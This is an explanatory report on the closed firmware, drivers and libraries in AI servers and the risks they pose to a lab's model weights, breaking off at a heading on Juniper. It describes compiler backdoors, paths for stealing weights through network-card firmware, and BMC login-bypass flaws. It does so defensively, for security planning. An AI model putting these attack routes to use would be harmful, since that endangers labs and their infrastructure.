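# Closed-source drivers, libraries and firmware that AI labs cannot rebuild or audit

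## What does a lab lose when it receives only the binary?

Vendors supply closed-source software without its source code, the text that programmers write and can read. Customers instead get a binary, which is compiled machine code that a processor can run but a person can read only with great effort. AI labs write their own training and serving programs and use much open-source software, but they also depend on a good deal of closed-source code that comes with the graphics processors (GPUs), network cards and management chips in their servers.

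The dependence matters because some of these servers hold a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. RAND, a US research organisation, devoted a long report to preventing this theft (RAND, 2024).

When a technician connects power to a server holding such weights, the baseboard management controller (BMC) starts first. The BMC is a small separate computer on the server board through which staff can control and reinstall the machine remotely. According to CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, BMCs operate separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the system is shut down. The BMC runs firmware, which is software on a device's own small processors, below the operating system. NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, calls this firmware "highly privileged"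 and warns that attackers can use it to control a server while bypassing traditional security tools.

The main processors then run their own start-up firmware, which loads the operating system. The operating system loads drivers, which run on the host computer and let programs use each device. The GPU and the network card run firmware too. The lab's own program starts last, and it calls libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines, for the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer.

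A compiler, the program that translates source code into a binary, discards most of what helps a human reader. Suppose the BMC's source contains a function named "check update signature", a comment that explains it, and a line that stops the update if the check fails. After compilation, the name and the comment are usually gone, leaving a call to a numbered address, a comparison and a conditional jump among a great many similar instructions. If someone changes that one jump, the BMC will install any update an attacker sends. A competent reviewer with the source would probably notice such a change quickly, but with only the binary she would first have to find where the check happens.

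### Auditing and rebuilding

A lab that receives only the binary cannot audit the code, so it does not know what the code does. It also cannot rebuild the code by compiling the source into a working binary itself. Rebuilding would let the lab confirm that the binary in its server came from a given source. It could also let the lab correct a flaw the day it learns of the problem, instead of waiting for the vendor.

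A lab can lose either the ability to audit code or the ability to rebuild it while keeping the other. For example, if a BMC vendor lets the lab's engineers read its source in a guarded room but withholds the compiler settings and build scripts, the engineers can audit the code. But they cannot show that the firmware in their racks was built from that source, and they cannot fix any flaws they find.

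A vendor could also hand over everything, and the lab could compile it into exactly the vendor's binary, without anyone at the lab ever reading the code. Permission to audit code does not ensure an adequate audit, even over many years, as open-source software shows. RAND notes that Log4j, a very widely used logging component, contained the Log4Shell vulnerability for close to a decade, although anyone could have read and compiled the source. Criminals exploited the vulnerability before it was disclosed.

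Reading the source will not reveal every backdoor, or hidden means of entry. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes one that it would miss. Thompson first altered a compiler so that, when it compiled the UNIX login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this at once, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and could then delete the alterations from the source. The installed compiler still inserted them into any new compiler built from the clean source, so the login program stayed open to him "with no trace in source anywhere".

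An auditor who reads the source code of both programs line by line will not find the backdoor. A lab that rebuilds the login program with the same compiler will also miss it, because the lab's copy will contain the same backdoor and match the vendor's exactly. Thompson added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode instead, and that such bugs are harder to detect in lower-level programs. Firmware is low-level. Source code is still useful to a defender, because the attacker has to tamper with the compiler first. But a lab that trusts a rebuilt binary is also trusting every tool used to build it.

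### Hashes, signatures, roots of trust and reproducible builds

Four technical terms come up whenever a vendor or a lab tries to make good these losses.

A hash is a fixed-length string, often 256 bits, that a function computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a different one, and with a sound function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes is therefore a reliable way to check whether two files are identical, but it doesn't show what either file does.

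A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain private key approved exactly this file. The vendor computes the file's hash and combines it with its secret private key. A device with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check the signature against it. Nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

The root of trust is the hardware and fixed code that make the first such check at start-up. Nothing earlier in the start-up can check this code, and later checks depend on it. Typically it is a small program in permanent memory, together with the vendor's public key or a hash of that key. It checks the first firmware image and starts it, that image checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If the root of trust accepts only firmware signed with the vendor's key, the device will reject firmware that the lab has corrected and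 compiled. A lab may therefore be able to rebuild a binary for comparison but not install its own version.

*Definitions*, from the Reproducible Builds project, calls a build reproducible if any party can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the binary from the same source code, build environment and build instructions. Ordinary builds often fail this test for reasons such as a timestamp or directory name ending up inside the file. The lab also cannot produce the vendor's signature and may have to strip it out before comparing binaries. The project's *Making plans* advises documenting and scripting any such step so that reviewers can follow it.

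A reproducible build is worth more once somebody has reproduced it. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines a "verified" reproducible build as one that an independent party has confirmed. Several such parties can agree on the correct result, and any copy that differs from it then deserves scrutiny. A lab cannot get this check for a binary whose source the vendor withholds.

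### Six ways closed code can fail

The server's closed code can fail the lab in six ways. Most have happened before, and RAND's appendix of real attacks includes cases of several.

1. Someone alters the image after release, perhaps on a download site or in a warehouse. The vendor's source, build system and key are all sound. The file that arrives is no longer the file the vendor approved.

2. The lab runs a genuine release that is outdated and flawed. An attacker can also reinstall an old release deliberately, since its signature is as valid as on the day the vendor made it. The LastPass breach began with a vulnerability for which a patch had existed for more than two years, though in a media program on an employee's home computer and not in firmware.

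3. An attacker steals the vendor's signing key and approves malicious code with it. RAND reports that hundreds of pieces of malware from several attackers used code-signing keys stolen from Microsoft.

4. An attacker compromises the build system at the vendor and adds code between the source and the binary. The vendor then signs the result in good faith. This happened at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, whose corrupted updates reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA itself.

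5. The vendor's own source contains a flaw or a backdoor. It may be an honest mistake, as with the vulnerability in Intel's AMT, a remote-management feature embedded in the company's chips. It may also be deliberate. The CIA and German intelligence covertly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, and through it had access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades.

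6. The vendor stops supplying fixes. It may end support for an old product, close down, or decline to pay. When researchers revealed a flaw in Onity's hotel locks, the repair needed new hardware in every lock, and the company refused for months to pay for the replacement circuit boards.

The two lost abilities, rebuilding and auditing, address different problems on this list. A lab that could rebuild from the vendor's true source would notice an image altered after release, an image signed with a stolen key, or an image from a compromised build system, because in all three cases the vendor's binary would not match the lab's build (unless the lab's own compiler carried the same corruption). The lab could also patch an outdated or abandoned product itself, if the device accepted the lab's version. Rebuilding would not expose a backdoor in the source, because the two binaries would still match.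 Only an audit could find that backdoor, and only if the auditor were skilled enough.

For the same reason, rules about how vendors build software give labs only partial protection. RAND recommends SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording how a binary was built, but cautions that it does not rule out tampering with the source or malicious code that the provider added on purpose.

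### The attacker

How much each failure matters depends on who is trying to cause it. RAND sorts operations into five grades of "operational capacity" and matches each with a security level meant to resist it. The lowest grade is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000. The fourth is comparable to 100 experienced people spending a year and up to $10 million on one operation. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), repeats the full wording of the grades.

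The fifth grade is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. They can use infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, legal cover, and intercepted communications. Only the most capable states run such operations, and they run only a handful.

Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand this last attacker. A non-profit task force that works with the AI labs is now turning it into a standard. The preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes the same attacker, with 1,000 experts, years of work and budgets of up to $1 billion. RAND considered only the theft of weights, but the draft also aims to preserve the integrity and availability of a lab's models and research. Under the draft, malicious firmware could therefore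 do serious harm without stealing any weights, for example by corrupting a training run.

These figures are unmeasured planning assumptions. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, who agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about strong ones. Some thought the measures for the third level would stop anyone, while others claimed that no system could significantly hinder attackers of the fifth grade. Supply-chain attacks were among the subjects they disagreed about most.

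Even so, there is a good case that stolen keys, compromised build systems and bad source code matter most against a state of this kind. In all three cases, the lab receives a file with a valid signature from the right vendor, so the file passes the routine check. An image altered after release fails that check. A lab that keeps an inventory can also spot an outdated release or a missing fix by comparing version numbers and reading the vendor's support dates. RAND recommends that labs install critical updates, including firmware, on production systems within seven days. This is sensible advice for dealing with old flaws, but if the vendor's build system is compromised, the lab installs the malicious code sooner.

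The three also suit a state's resources. Breaking into a vendor or placing an employee there takes patience and people, and a grade-five attacker has plenty of both. A government may not need to break in, because it can compel a company by law, reach a secret agreement with it, or buy it, as happened with Crypto AG. The effort is also easier to justify when it serves more than one operation. A single corrupted release can reach every customer of the vendor, and states reuse the capabilities they build. The attackers behind Stuxnet reportedly had to compromise five vendors before they reached their target in Iran's nuclear programme.

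A state can also look for honest mistakes in the vendor's code instead of planting flaws, and it may be better placed to find them than the lab is. RAND cites several breaches, including the theft of Microsoft source code by the criminal group Lapsus$. If criminals can steal a vendor's source code, the lab should assume that an intelligence service can too, and that it can then read code the lab is not allowed to see.

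The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through the software supply chain as highly feasible even for weak attackers, because AI development relies on open-source components to which almost anyone can offer a contribution. They thought compromising hardware suppliers was much harder for amateurs, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence. Closed firmware from a GPU maker is probably closer to the hardware case, so weak attackers will mostly fail to compromise it and the main threat comes from strong ones.

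Public cases are a poor guide to how often highly resourced state attacks succeed. Many of the national-security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. Even at SL4, one level below SL5, RAND asks that all hardware undergo source-code auditing, and it calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap".

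## Which parts of an AI server are closed?

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a server with eight of the company's Blackwell GPUs. It also runs closed code on parts other than the GPUs and network cards that worried RAND. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists versions of at least fifteen pieces of firmware. They run on NVIDIA's own chips, power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, a Broadcom switch, and an Astera Labs retimer (a chip that cleans up fast electrical signals as they cross the board). An earlier edition, *Version 25.02.6*, also lists firmware for three network cards. A lab that buys this server therefore depends on devices from at least five companies, plus the maker of the main processors.

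Some of these pieces matter more than others. Firmware in a power supply could switch the server off, or perhaps damage it, but it has no obvious way to read a model's weights. GPU firmware is much closer to the weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GPU can only compute on data that is unencrypted in its own memory. A model's weights therefore have to be there in readable form while it runs.

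The table describes a typical NVIDIA-based server in late 2026. Details vary between manufacturers, particularly for the BMC and the start-up firmware.

| Layer | What it can reach | Is the source public? | Who signs it | How it is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU boot code and VBIOS (the start-up image stored beside the GPU) | The GPU's control processors, before any driver loads | No | NVIDIA | The first boot code is fixed in the chip; the VBIOS comes in a firmware bundle |
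| Firmware for the GSP and the GPU's security processors | GPU memory, including weights | No | NVIDIA | GSP firmware comes with each driver release |
| Kernel driver | All host memory, and the GPU | Yes, since 2022 | The Linux distributor, or the lab if it compiles its own | Driver package or the lab's own build |
| User-mode CUDA driver and runtime | Whatever the lab's program can reach: weights, prompts, network connections | No | NVIDIA or the distributor signs the package | Same release as the kernel driver |
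| Compiler back end | Every GPU routine that it translates | No | As above | CUDA toolkit |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN (mathematics libraries) | Same as the lab's program | No | As above | CUDA toolkit or a separate package |
| Network cards | All traffic in and out; host memory and often GPU memory | No | NVIDIA, for its own cards | Update tool or firmware bundle |
| Switches between GPUs and other devices | Data in transit, which can include weights | Mostly no | NVIDIA for its own switches | Firmware bundle |
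| BMC | Power, start-up, other devices' firmware, and its own network port | Partly, where the maker starts from an open project | Usually the server maker | Over the BMC's network interface |
| CPU start-up firmware and microcode (corrections to the processor's built-in instructions) | All host memory | Partly for start-up firmware; no for microcode | Server maker for the first, CPU maker for the second | Through the BMC; the operating system can also load microcode |

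### Access to the weights and a way out

Stealing a model's weights requires access to them and a way to send them out. GSP firmware has access, but the GPU has no outside network port, so malicious code there would probably need another component to send the weights out. Network-card firmware can have both, because labs with large clusters commonly let the card copy data directly to and from GPU memory, which is faster than going through the main processors.

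Some of these cards are effectively small servers inside the larger one. NVIDIA lists a BlueField-3 model with eight Arm processor cores, 16 GB of memory and its own BMC. The DGX B200's GPU tray also has a management controller, the HMC, which is separate from the host's BMC. A lab that has secured only the host's BMC may therefore have left two other management controllers unsecured.

An attacker who controls a BMC can reach GPU memory indirectly, even though the BMC does not normally read it. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains that staff can send firmware for most of the machine through the BMC. The same is true when another company builds the server. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* says owners can update the firmware on NVIDIA's H100 board through iDRAC, Dell's BMC. An attacker who controls the BMC cannot forge NVIDIA's signature, but could try to reinstall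 an old release with a known flaw.

A lab that changes server makers gets a different BMC, but much of the other firmware stays the same. Cisco specifies release 40.47.2526 for the ConnectX-8 network cards in its C880A M8 server, and NVIDIA supplies the same release for its own GB300 racks. If an attacker corrupted that release at NVIDIA, customers of both companies would be exposed.

Vendors also tell customers little about what changes between releases. For one version of the DGX B300's start-up firmware, NVIDIA's entire description is "Incorporated security updates". NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* recomm

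 upgrading because of "security hardening enhancements", without naming a flaw. This vagueness is reasonable, since details would help attackers target customers who haven't updated yet, but it leaves the lab unable to judge how urgent an update is. Updates are also slow. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* allows about 85 minutes for the main part of one server if staff update its components in sequence, and about 11 more for the GPU tray. Some components don't start using their new firmware until someone cuts all power to the machine.

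### Processors inside the GPU

An NVIDIA GPU has several small control processors beside the cores that do the arithmetic, and each runs closed firmware. On recent models, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, running code fixed in the chip. The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up the GPU and manages its resources. The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts incoming data and erases memory that a program has finished using.

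Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to work out these roles from outside while studying confidential computing, a mode that aims to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the host machine. NVIDIA's overviews show the processors in diagrams with little explanation. The researchers therefore read the company's patents, added logging to the open kernel driver to see which processor it was communicating with, and loaded modified libraries to observe the closed components indirectly.

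Gu and colleagues still could not determine which processor switches the GPU into confidential mode and reports on its state. An NVIDIA talk had named the FSP, while the company's patents named SEC2. The researchers argue that the answer doesn't affect security, because the customer has to trust both processors anyway. That is reasonable for a customer who has decided to trust all of NVIDIA's firmware, but a lab deciding which firmware image to examine first needs to know which processor does this work.

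The start-up order is also unclear. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. But Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's kernel driver that SEC2 can start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. Both may be right about different chips or configurations, which an engineer with the firmware source could probably check in an afternoon.

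Even programmers who write drivers for these GPUs run into this problem. *VBIOS*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the start-up image of an older GPU, from the Ampere generation. The image contains two partitions of secure firmware (FwSec), one of which holds the code that loads other control processors before the driver starts. The developers write, "It is not clear why FwSec has 2 different partitions in the ROM".

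Missing documentation can hinder an audit as much as missing source code. Software controls a GPU by reading and writing registers, which are numbered locations that hold settings and status. Gu and colleagues scanned the whole 16 MB register space of an H100, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, NVIDIA's firewall hid nearly everything from the host, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA has not published a description of each register, so the researchers could not tell whether any of the exposed ones was dangerous. They asked NVIDIA to explain what those registers do and why the host needs them.

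### What did NVIDIA open in 2022?

The kernel driver is the only layer in the table that NVIDIA has opened. It consists of kernel modules, which run inside the core of the operating system with access to all the host's memory. In May 2022, NVIDIA began publishing the source of these modules with each Linux driver release, under licences that let anyone modify and redistribute them. Two years later, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) announced that the open version would become the default. NVIDIA still offers proprietary modules for four older generations, up to Hopper, but Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open ones.

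A lab can audit and rebuild these modules, so its engineers can fix a flaw themselves. But NVIDIA publishes the source as snapshots of a larger internal codebase, so outsiders may not see each change separately. The modules must also run with GSP firmware and user-mode components from the same driver release. This requirement is in NVIDIA's build instructions and Debian's package. A lab therefore cannot upgrade the firmware while keeping a version of the modules it has already audited, and has to read NVIDIA's changes with each upgrade.

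The modules were also easier to open because NVIDIA had already moved much of their work into firmware on the GSP and only had to publish what remained in the kernel. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's explanation that its driver is "split between" the main processor and the GSP. The technical blog threedots.ovh observed in 2022 that this split let NVIDIA keep proprietary code out of the host's kernel without publishing that code.

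Owners of some older GPUs can avoid the GSP firmware. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes a setting that turns it off, and the proprietary modules can then do its work on the main processor. The open modules always need the firmware. Blackwell GPUs require the open modules, so their owners have to run the closed GSP firmware.

Labs are probably still better off with the closed code on the GPU than in the host's kernel, where it could read every program's memory and would be very hard to confine. On the GPU, it has to communicate with the host through an interface, and the lab can now read the host's side of that interface. But the interface is large. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP. The closed code is also now on the device that holds the weights, which is a concern for a lab worried about theft.

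### How much code moved?

File sizes give a rough idea of how much code is closed. threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* recorded a 34 MB GSP image in 2021. By the first open driver release in 2022, the image had grown to 39 MB. In that release, the main compiled kernel component was 44 MB in the proprietary driver and 6.3 MB in the open one.

Some of the difference between the last two figures, about 38 MB, is code that the open driver doesn't need or that NVIDIA stores in another file, so the difference doesn't measure how much code NVIDIA moved into the GSP. The proprietary component supports older GPUs that have no GSP, and it can run newer ones without using theirs. It also contains embedded firmware for other control processors.

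Only about a quarter of the GSP image is code that the processor runs. The section table that threedots.ovh published shows about 9.7 MB of instructions in the main code section and about 29 MB in the main data section. This code is still larger than the whole open kernel component, which supports the claim that much of the driver's work now happens in the GSP. The comparison is rough, because the two processors use different instruction sets and the same source compiles to different sizes on each.

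Later totals are harder to interpret. The GSP firmware package for driver 550.163 takes up about 61 MB on a Debian system, while the one for driver 580.142, listed on mirrors.sunsite.dk, takes up about 103 MB. NVIDIA may have added features, support for more GPU generations, or both, but someone would have to take the images apart to find out.

A component's size also doesn't show how much power it has. In one of NVIDIA's switch trays, the BMC image is about 65 MB and the image for the external root of trust is about 225 KB. The smaller image matters more for start-up security because the firmware checks begin with it.

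### Libraries and compilers

The 2022 release did not include the CUDA components that run inside the lab's own programs. NVIDIA stated at the time that this user-mode software "remains closed source", and it ships the same binaries whichever kernel modules the customer chooses. These binaries include the CUDA driver library, which passes work to the GPU. NVIDIA also ships cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, and cuDNN, which supplies common neural-network operations, as binaries. These libraries can read the weights without exploiting an operating system flaw, because the lab's program passes the weights to them.

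Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data travels between the main processor and the GPU in confidential mode, and assessed five of them. They marked the sixth, which ordinary AI programs use to submit their work, "unknown" for both secrecy and integrity because the CUDA runtime and user-mode driver are closed.

Much of the software above and around these libraries is open, though. NVIDIA publishes the source of NCCL, which moves data between GPUs during training, and of CUTLASS, a collection of templates for writing fast matrix routines. PyTorch, the framework many labs use to write their models, is also open. A lab with enough skilled engineers can read and compile all of this, and can write its own routines for the operations that matter most.

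Even the open-source GPU code depends on a closed compiler. NVIDIA's tools first translate GPU source code into PTX, an intermediate form that engineers can read. A closed program, ptxas, then turns PTX into instructions for a particular GPU. If a lab compiles CUTLASS from source, ptxas still writes the final binary. Thompson described how a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it builds even when its own source code looks clean, and labs cannot read the source code of ptxas at all.

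### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD's software is considerably more open than NVIDIA's. AMD's kernel driver is part of the standard Linux kernel. ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, includes open-source math libraries and an open-source compiler that produces GPU machine instructions. A lab that switched to AMD could audit and rebuild most of the software between its program and the GPU.

It could not do this for the firmware. When Phoronix compared the two companies, AMD's folder in the Linux firmware collection held 80 MB of files, covering more than a decade of GPUs. A package index at deb.rwx.work lists a March 2026 version of AMD's graphics firmware at about 94 MB, in a section that Debian reserves for non-free firmware. A lab that chooses AMD therefore avoids the closed compiler and libraries but still has closed code on the device that holds the weights.

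How closed Google's TPUs are to an AI lab depends on whether the lab is part of Google. Google designs these AI chips with outside partners and writes most of the software, so its own AI researchers work for the company that holds the source code. Outside labs can read the source code of JAX, a framework for writing models, and much of the XLA compiler, but libtpu, the library that drives the chip, comes as a binary. They also mostly rent TPUs in Google's data centres, where Google controls the firmware.

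Amazon's Trainium chips are also partly closed. Amazon publishes the source of the kernel driver and some of the tools for writing routines, but customers have received much of the compiler and runtime as binaries. Customers use the chips through Amazon's cloud and cannot install their own firmware. A chip designer that also trains models can help its security team audit the chips by giving it access that no customer has, but the team must still trust the partners who supply parts of the design and manufacture the chips.

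### Owning and renting

Labs rent much of their computing from other companies, which control access to the firmware. Lenovo's instructions for checking the firmware versions in a GB300 server require the BMC's username and password. Cloud customers normally don't have these, so they can't check the versions themselves or install updates.

Some customers control part of the firmware as well as the software. Many customers rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the operator's hardware, with a real GPU attached. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, two virtual machines on the same host used different driver releases, 550.54.15 and 570.86.15. GSP firmware normally comes with the driver, so a customer who chooses the driver can also choose the GSP release. The operator still controls the VBIOS, the BMC, the network cards and the start-up firmware.

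Without confidential computing, the operator's administrators can also read the GPU's memory from the host. Confidential mode blocks that access and encrypts data on its way to the GPU, but this protection relies on NVIDIA's closed firmware. Whoever controls the host can still stop the service by switching the machine off.

Renting a server changes who can deal with several of the six failures. An owner can compare the server's firmware with the vendor's current release and replace an outdated image. A tenant has to ask the operator whether the firmware is current and trust the answer. If a vendor abandons a product, the owner can remove it from the rack, while the tenant can only move its work elsewhere. Stolen keys, compromised build systems and bad source code threaten both, and the tenant also faces risks from the operator's own build system and staff.

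A large cloud operator has advantages that a lab may lack. It buys enough hardware to demand better terms from vendors, and some operators design their own security chips and management firmware. A very good firmware team at the operator could well defend against a state better than a mediocre team at the lab. But the lab benefits from that team's work only if the operator shares what it finds, and the operator's own firmware is usually closed to the lab too.

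## What can outsiders learn from a binary, and what have they missed?

A lab that cannot get a vendor's source code can still study the binary. Security researchers do this routinely and have found serious flaws in the kinds of firmware that run AI servers. But they overlooked a deliberate backdoor in widely used network equipment for more than three years.

### Four ways to study closed code

An analyst usually starts with a disassembler, which turns the bytes of a binary into a list of processor instructions. A decompiler goes further and reconstructs something resembling source code. The NSA publishes Ghidra, a popular free tool that does both.

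Decompiling does not bring back the names and comments that compilation removed. For *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues decompiled the firmware of a Juniper network device and had to invent a name for every function and variable, based on what each seemed to do. They also could not tell whether a given loop was a "for" loop or some other kind in Juniper's source. If an analyst misjudges what a function does, the name they give it will mislead later readers of the code.

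An analyst can avoid much of this reading by matching the functions in a new release with those in the old one and reading only what changed. If the vendor has quietly fixed a flaw, the changed function shows where it was. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, call a patch "a roadmap to the bug". Vague release notes such as NVIDIA's "Incorporated security updates" therefore delay an attacker only for as long as the comparison takes.

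Fuzzing requires much less understanding of the code. The analyst feeds a program millions of random or damaged inputs and watches for crashes. This works well for finding common mistakes, but not for bugs that appear only under rare conditions. FFmpeg, a video library, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet every fuzzer missed a flaw that it contained for 16 years. Triggering the flaw required a video frame divided into 65,536 slices, while real video uses only a handful.

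Firmware is harder to fuzz than a video library, because the analyst has to get inputs to a small processor inside a device and detect when that processor crashes. One solution is to run the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the chip. Doing this for NVIDIA's GSP firmware would require imitating much of the surrounding GPU as well.

Finally, the analyst can record what the device sends and receives, without examining the code. This can expose an unexpected network connection or data that should have been encrypted. But a backdoor that waits for its owner to contact it will produce no traffic to record until then.

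### Encryption, missing manuals and licences

Some vendors encrypt their firmware, and the device decrypts it with a key stored inside the chip. An analyst can see the encrypted file's size and hash, and can tell that a new release differs from the old one, but cannot see how. To read the code, she would have to extract the key from the chip or steal it from the vendor, and a state is much more able to do either than a customer.

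AMI, a company that supplies firmware to many server makers, does not encrypt its BMC firmware. Eclypsium warned in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* that this makes a flaw easier to exploit once attackers have found it. NVIDIA's GSP image must also be at least partly unencrypted, since threedots.ovh was able to list its sections. Readable firmware is probably better for a lab whose main concern is an attack by a state. Encryption would stop weak attackers and the lab's own analysts from reading the firmware, but a state that had stolen the source code could still read that.

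Missing documentation, such as NVIDIA's unpublished register descriptions, slows analysis but does not stop it, because an analyst can sometimes work out what a register does by experiment.

Software licences, including NVIDIA's for the CUDA toolkit, commonly forbid customers to reverse-engineer the software. The law overrides such terms in some circumstances. In the European Union, for example, a lawful user may decompile a program where this is necessary to make other software work with it. Some vendors also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set conditions. A lab that spends billions on GPUs could ask for written permission to reverse-engineer as part of the purchase contract. It should do so, because the licence will not deter an intelligence service from reverse-engineering the same software.

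### NVIDIA's confidential mode from the outside

The most detailed public attempt to understand closed code on an AI server is the IBM and Ohio State study of NVIDIA's confidential computing. Gu and colleagues assigned one of a server's eight H100 GPUs to a protected virtual machine, then took the role of a hostile operator who controls the host and wants the customer's data.

The researchers observed the GPU's firmware from the host's side, without disassembling it. They added logging to the open kernel driver to record every command it sent to the GSP and every reply. The log showed the commands as numeric codes, so the researchers replaced these with the names of the 1,588 command types, which they extracted from NVIDIA's software development kit. Without the open driver and the kit, they would have had much less to work with.

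In this mode, the virtual machine and the GPU cannot read each other's protected memory. They exchange data through the staging buffer, a shared area that the host can read and alter. The sender therefore has to encrypt anything secret and sign anything the host must not change before putting it there. Gu and colleagues examined what NVIDIA's software left exposed on each of the six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU.

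| Path | What travels on it | What the host can see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Requests to the GPU and its replies | See headers and queue positions, but not contents; possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Blocks of data that the driver reads or writes | Estimate a block's size from the time the transfer takes |
| Memory faults | Reports of programming errors | See when the GPU logs a new fault |
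| Unified memory | Instructions for managing memory that the GPU and main processor share | See and alter the queue that sets up the encrypted channels, though the GPU checks signatures on the commands |
| Memory erasure | Orders to wipe memory after use | Read the orders; alter the signal that reports completion |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and GPU programs | Unknown |

The leaks on the first five paths are fairly modest. The timing leak is typical. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine and found that blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than blocks of 256 bytes or less. A hostile operator could use the difference to infer something about the customer's activity, but could not read the data. Interference with the erasure signal is more worrying, because the driver might then reuse memory that the GPU has not finished wiping.

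Gu and colleagues could see what some parts of the system did but not why. SEC2, the security processor that erases memory, can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so its completion signals travel unprotected. They found no explanation for this design. They also found that recent drivers create a key for encrypting erasure orders but never use it, and they guess that NVIDIA plans to use it later.

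The register scan had a similar problem. With confidential mode off, about 8 percent of the locations returned a value and about 80 percent returned an error. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero. A zero can mean that NVIDIA's firewall is hiding a register or that there is no register at that location, and the researchers could not tell which. The scan read the registers but did not write to them, so it did not show which of the 1,042 exposed ones a hostile host could change.

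The biggest gap in the study is the CUDA path, because it carries a model's weights to the GPU. The researchers wrote a small CUDA program and intercepted its calls to OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library. They saw the closed driver fetch two sets of encryption keys, which suggests that it encrypts what it sends. They could not see which key it used for which data, or whether it left other details readable. They describe how the path ought to work but label this speculation.

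A team with time, skill and permission could probably answer this question by disassembling the CUDA driver, which is an ordinary file on the host. But a lab would still not know whether NVIDIA's firmware contains a backdoor. Gu and colleagues studied whether the host could break in and, like any user of confidential mode, they trusted the GPU's own firmware.

### A new flaw behind an old one

Binary analysis of MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware, found a flaw that a lab could act on. In 2021, criminals stole 112 GB of data from Gigabyte, a motherboard maker that works with AMI, and the data leaked. SecurityWeek reports that Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, based its research on the leaked data, which according to TechSpot included AMI's source code. Eclypsium disclosed several flaws in December 2022 and July 2023. One of the 2023 flaws let an attacker bypass the BMC's login.

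AMI fixed the original flaw, but when Eclypsium examined the same area again, it found a new flaw that let attackers bypass the login in a similar way, CVE-2024-54085 (a CVE number is a public identifier for a flaw). Eclypsium could not determine whether AMI's fix was incomplete or a change elsewhere had caused the new flaw, because it lay where several components meet. AMI's change history would probably have shown which.

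The flaw gave anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface full control of the server without a password. An attacker could install malware, replace firmware, damage components or put the server into a restart loop that its operators could not stop. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on HPE's Cray XD670, a server built for eight NVIDIA GPUs, and on an emulated Asus server. It also found the flawed code in an ASRockRack device without running it. More than a dozen manufacturers use AMI's software, and TechSpot lists NVIDIA among them. About 1,000 possibly vulnerable management interfaces were open to the internet.

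AMI had released its patches by 11 March 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported at the time that there was no evidence of attacks, and that HPE and Lenovo had already included the fix in their own updates. On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes it as the first BMC flaw listed there. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to act.

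A lab with HPE servers would have patched this vulnerability about three months before CISA listed it if the lab had followed RAND's seven-day rule. A lab whose server maker was slower to pass on AMI's fix could only have restricted access to the BMC and waited. The attackers may not have needed to analyze the binary themselves, since Eclypsium published technical details with its warning.

The case is encouraging because outsiders found a severe flaw and the vendor fixed it. But the researchers had help from leaked source code, which a lab cannot count on. The flaw also appears to have been an honest mistake that nobody had tried to hide.

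### Juniper's unauthorised code

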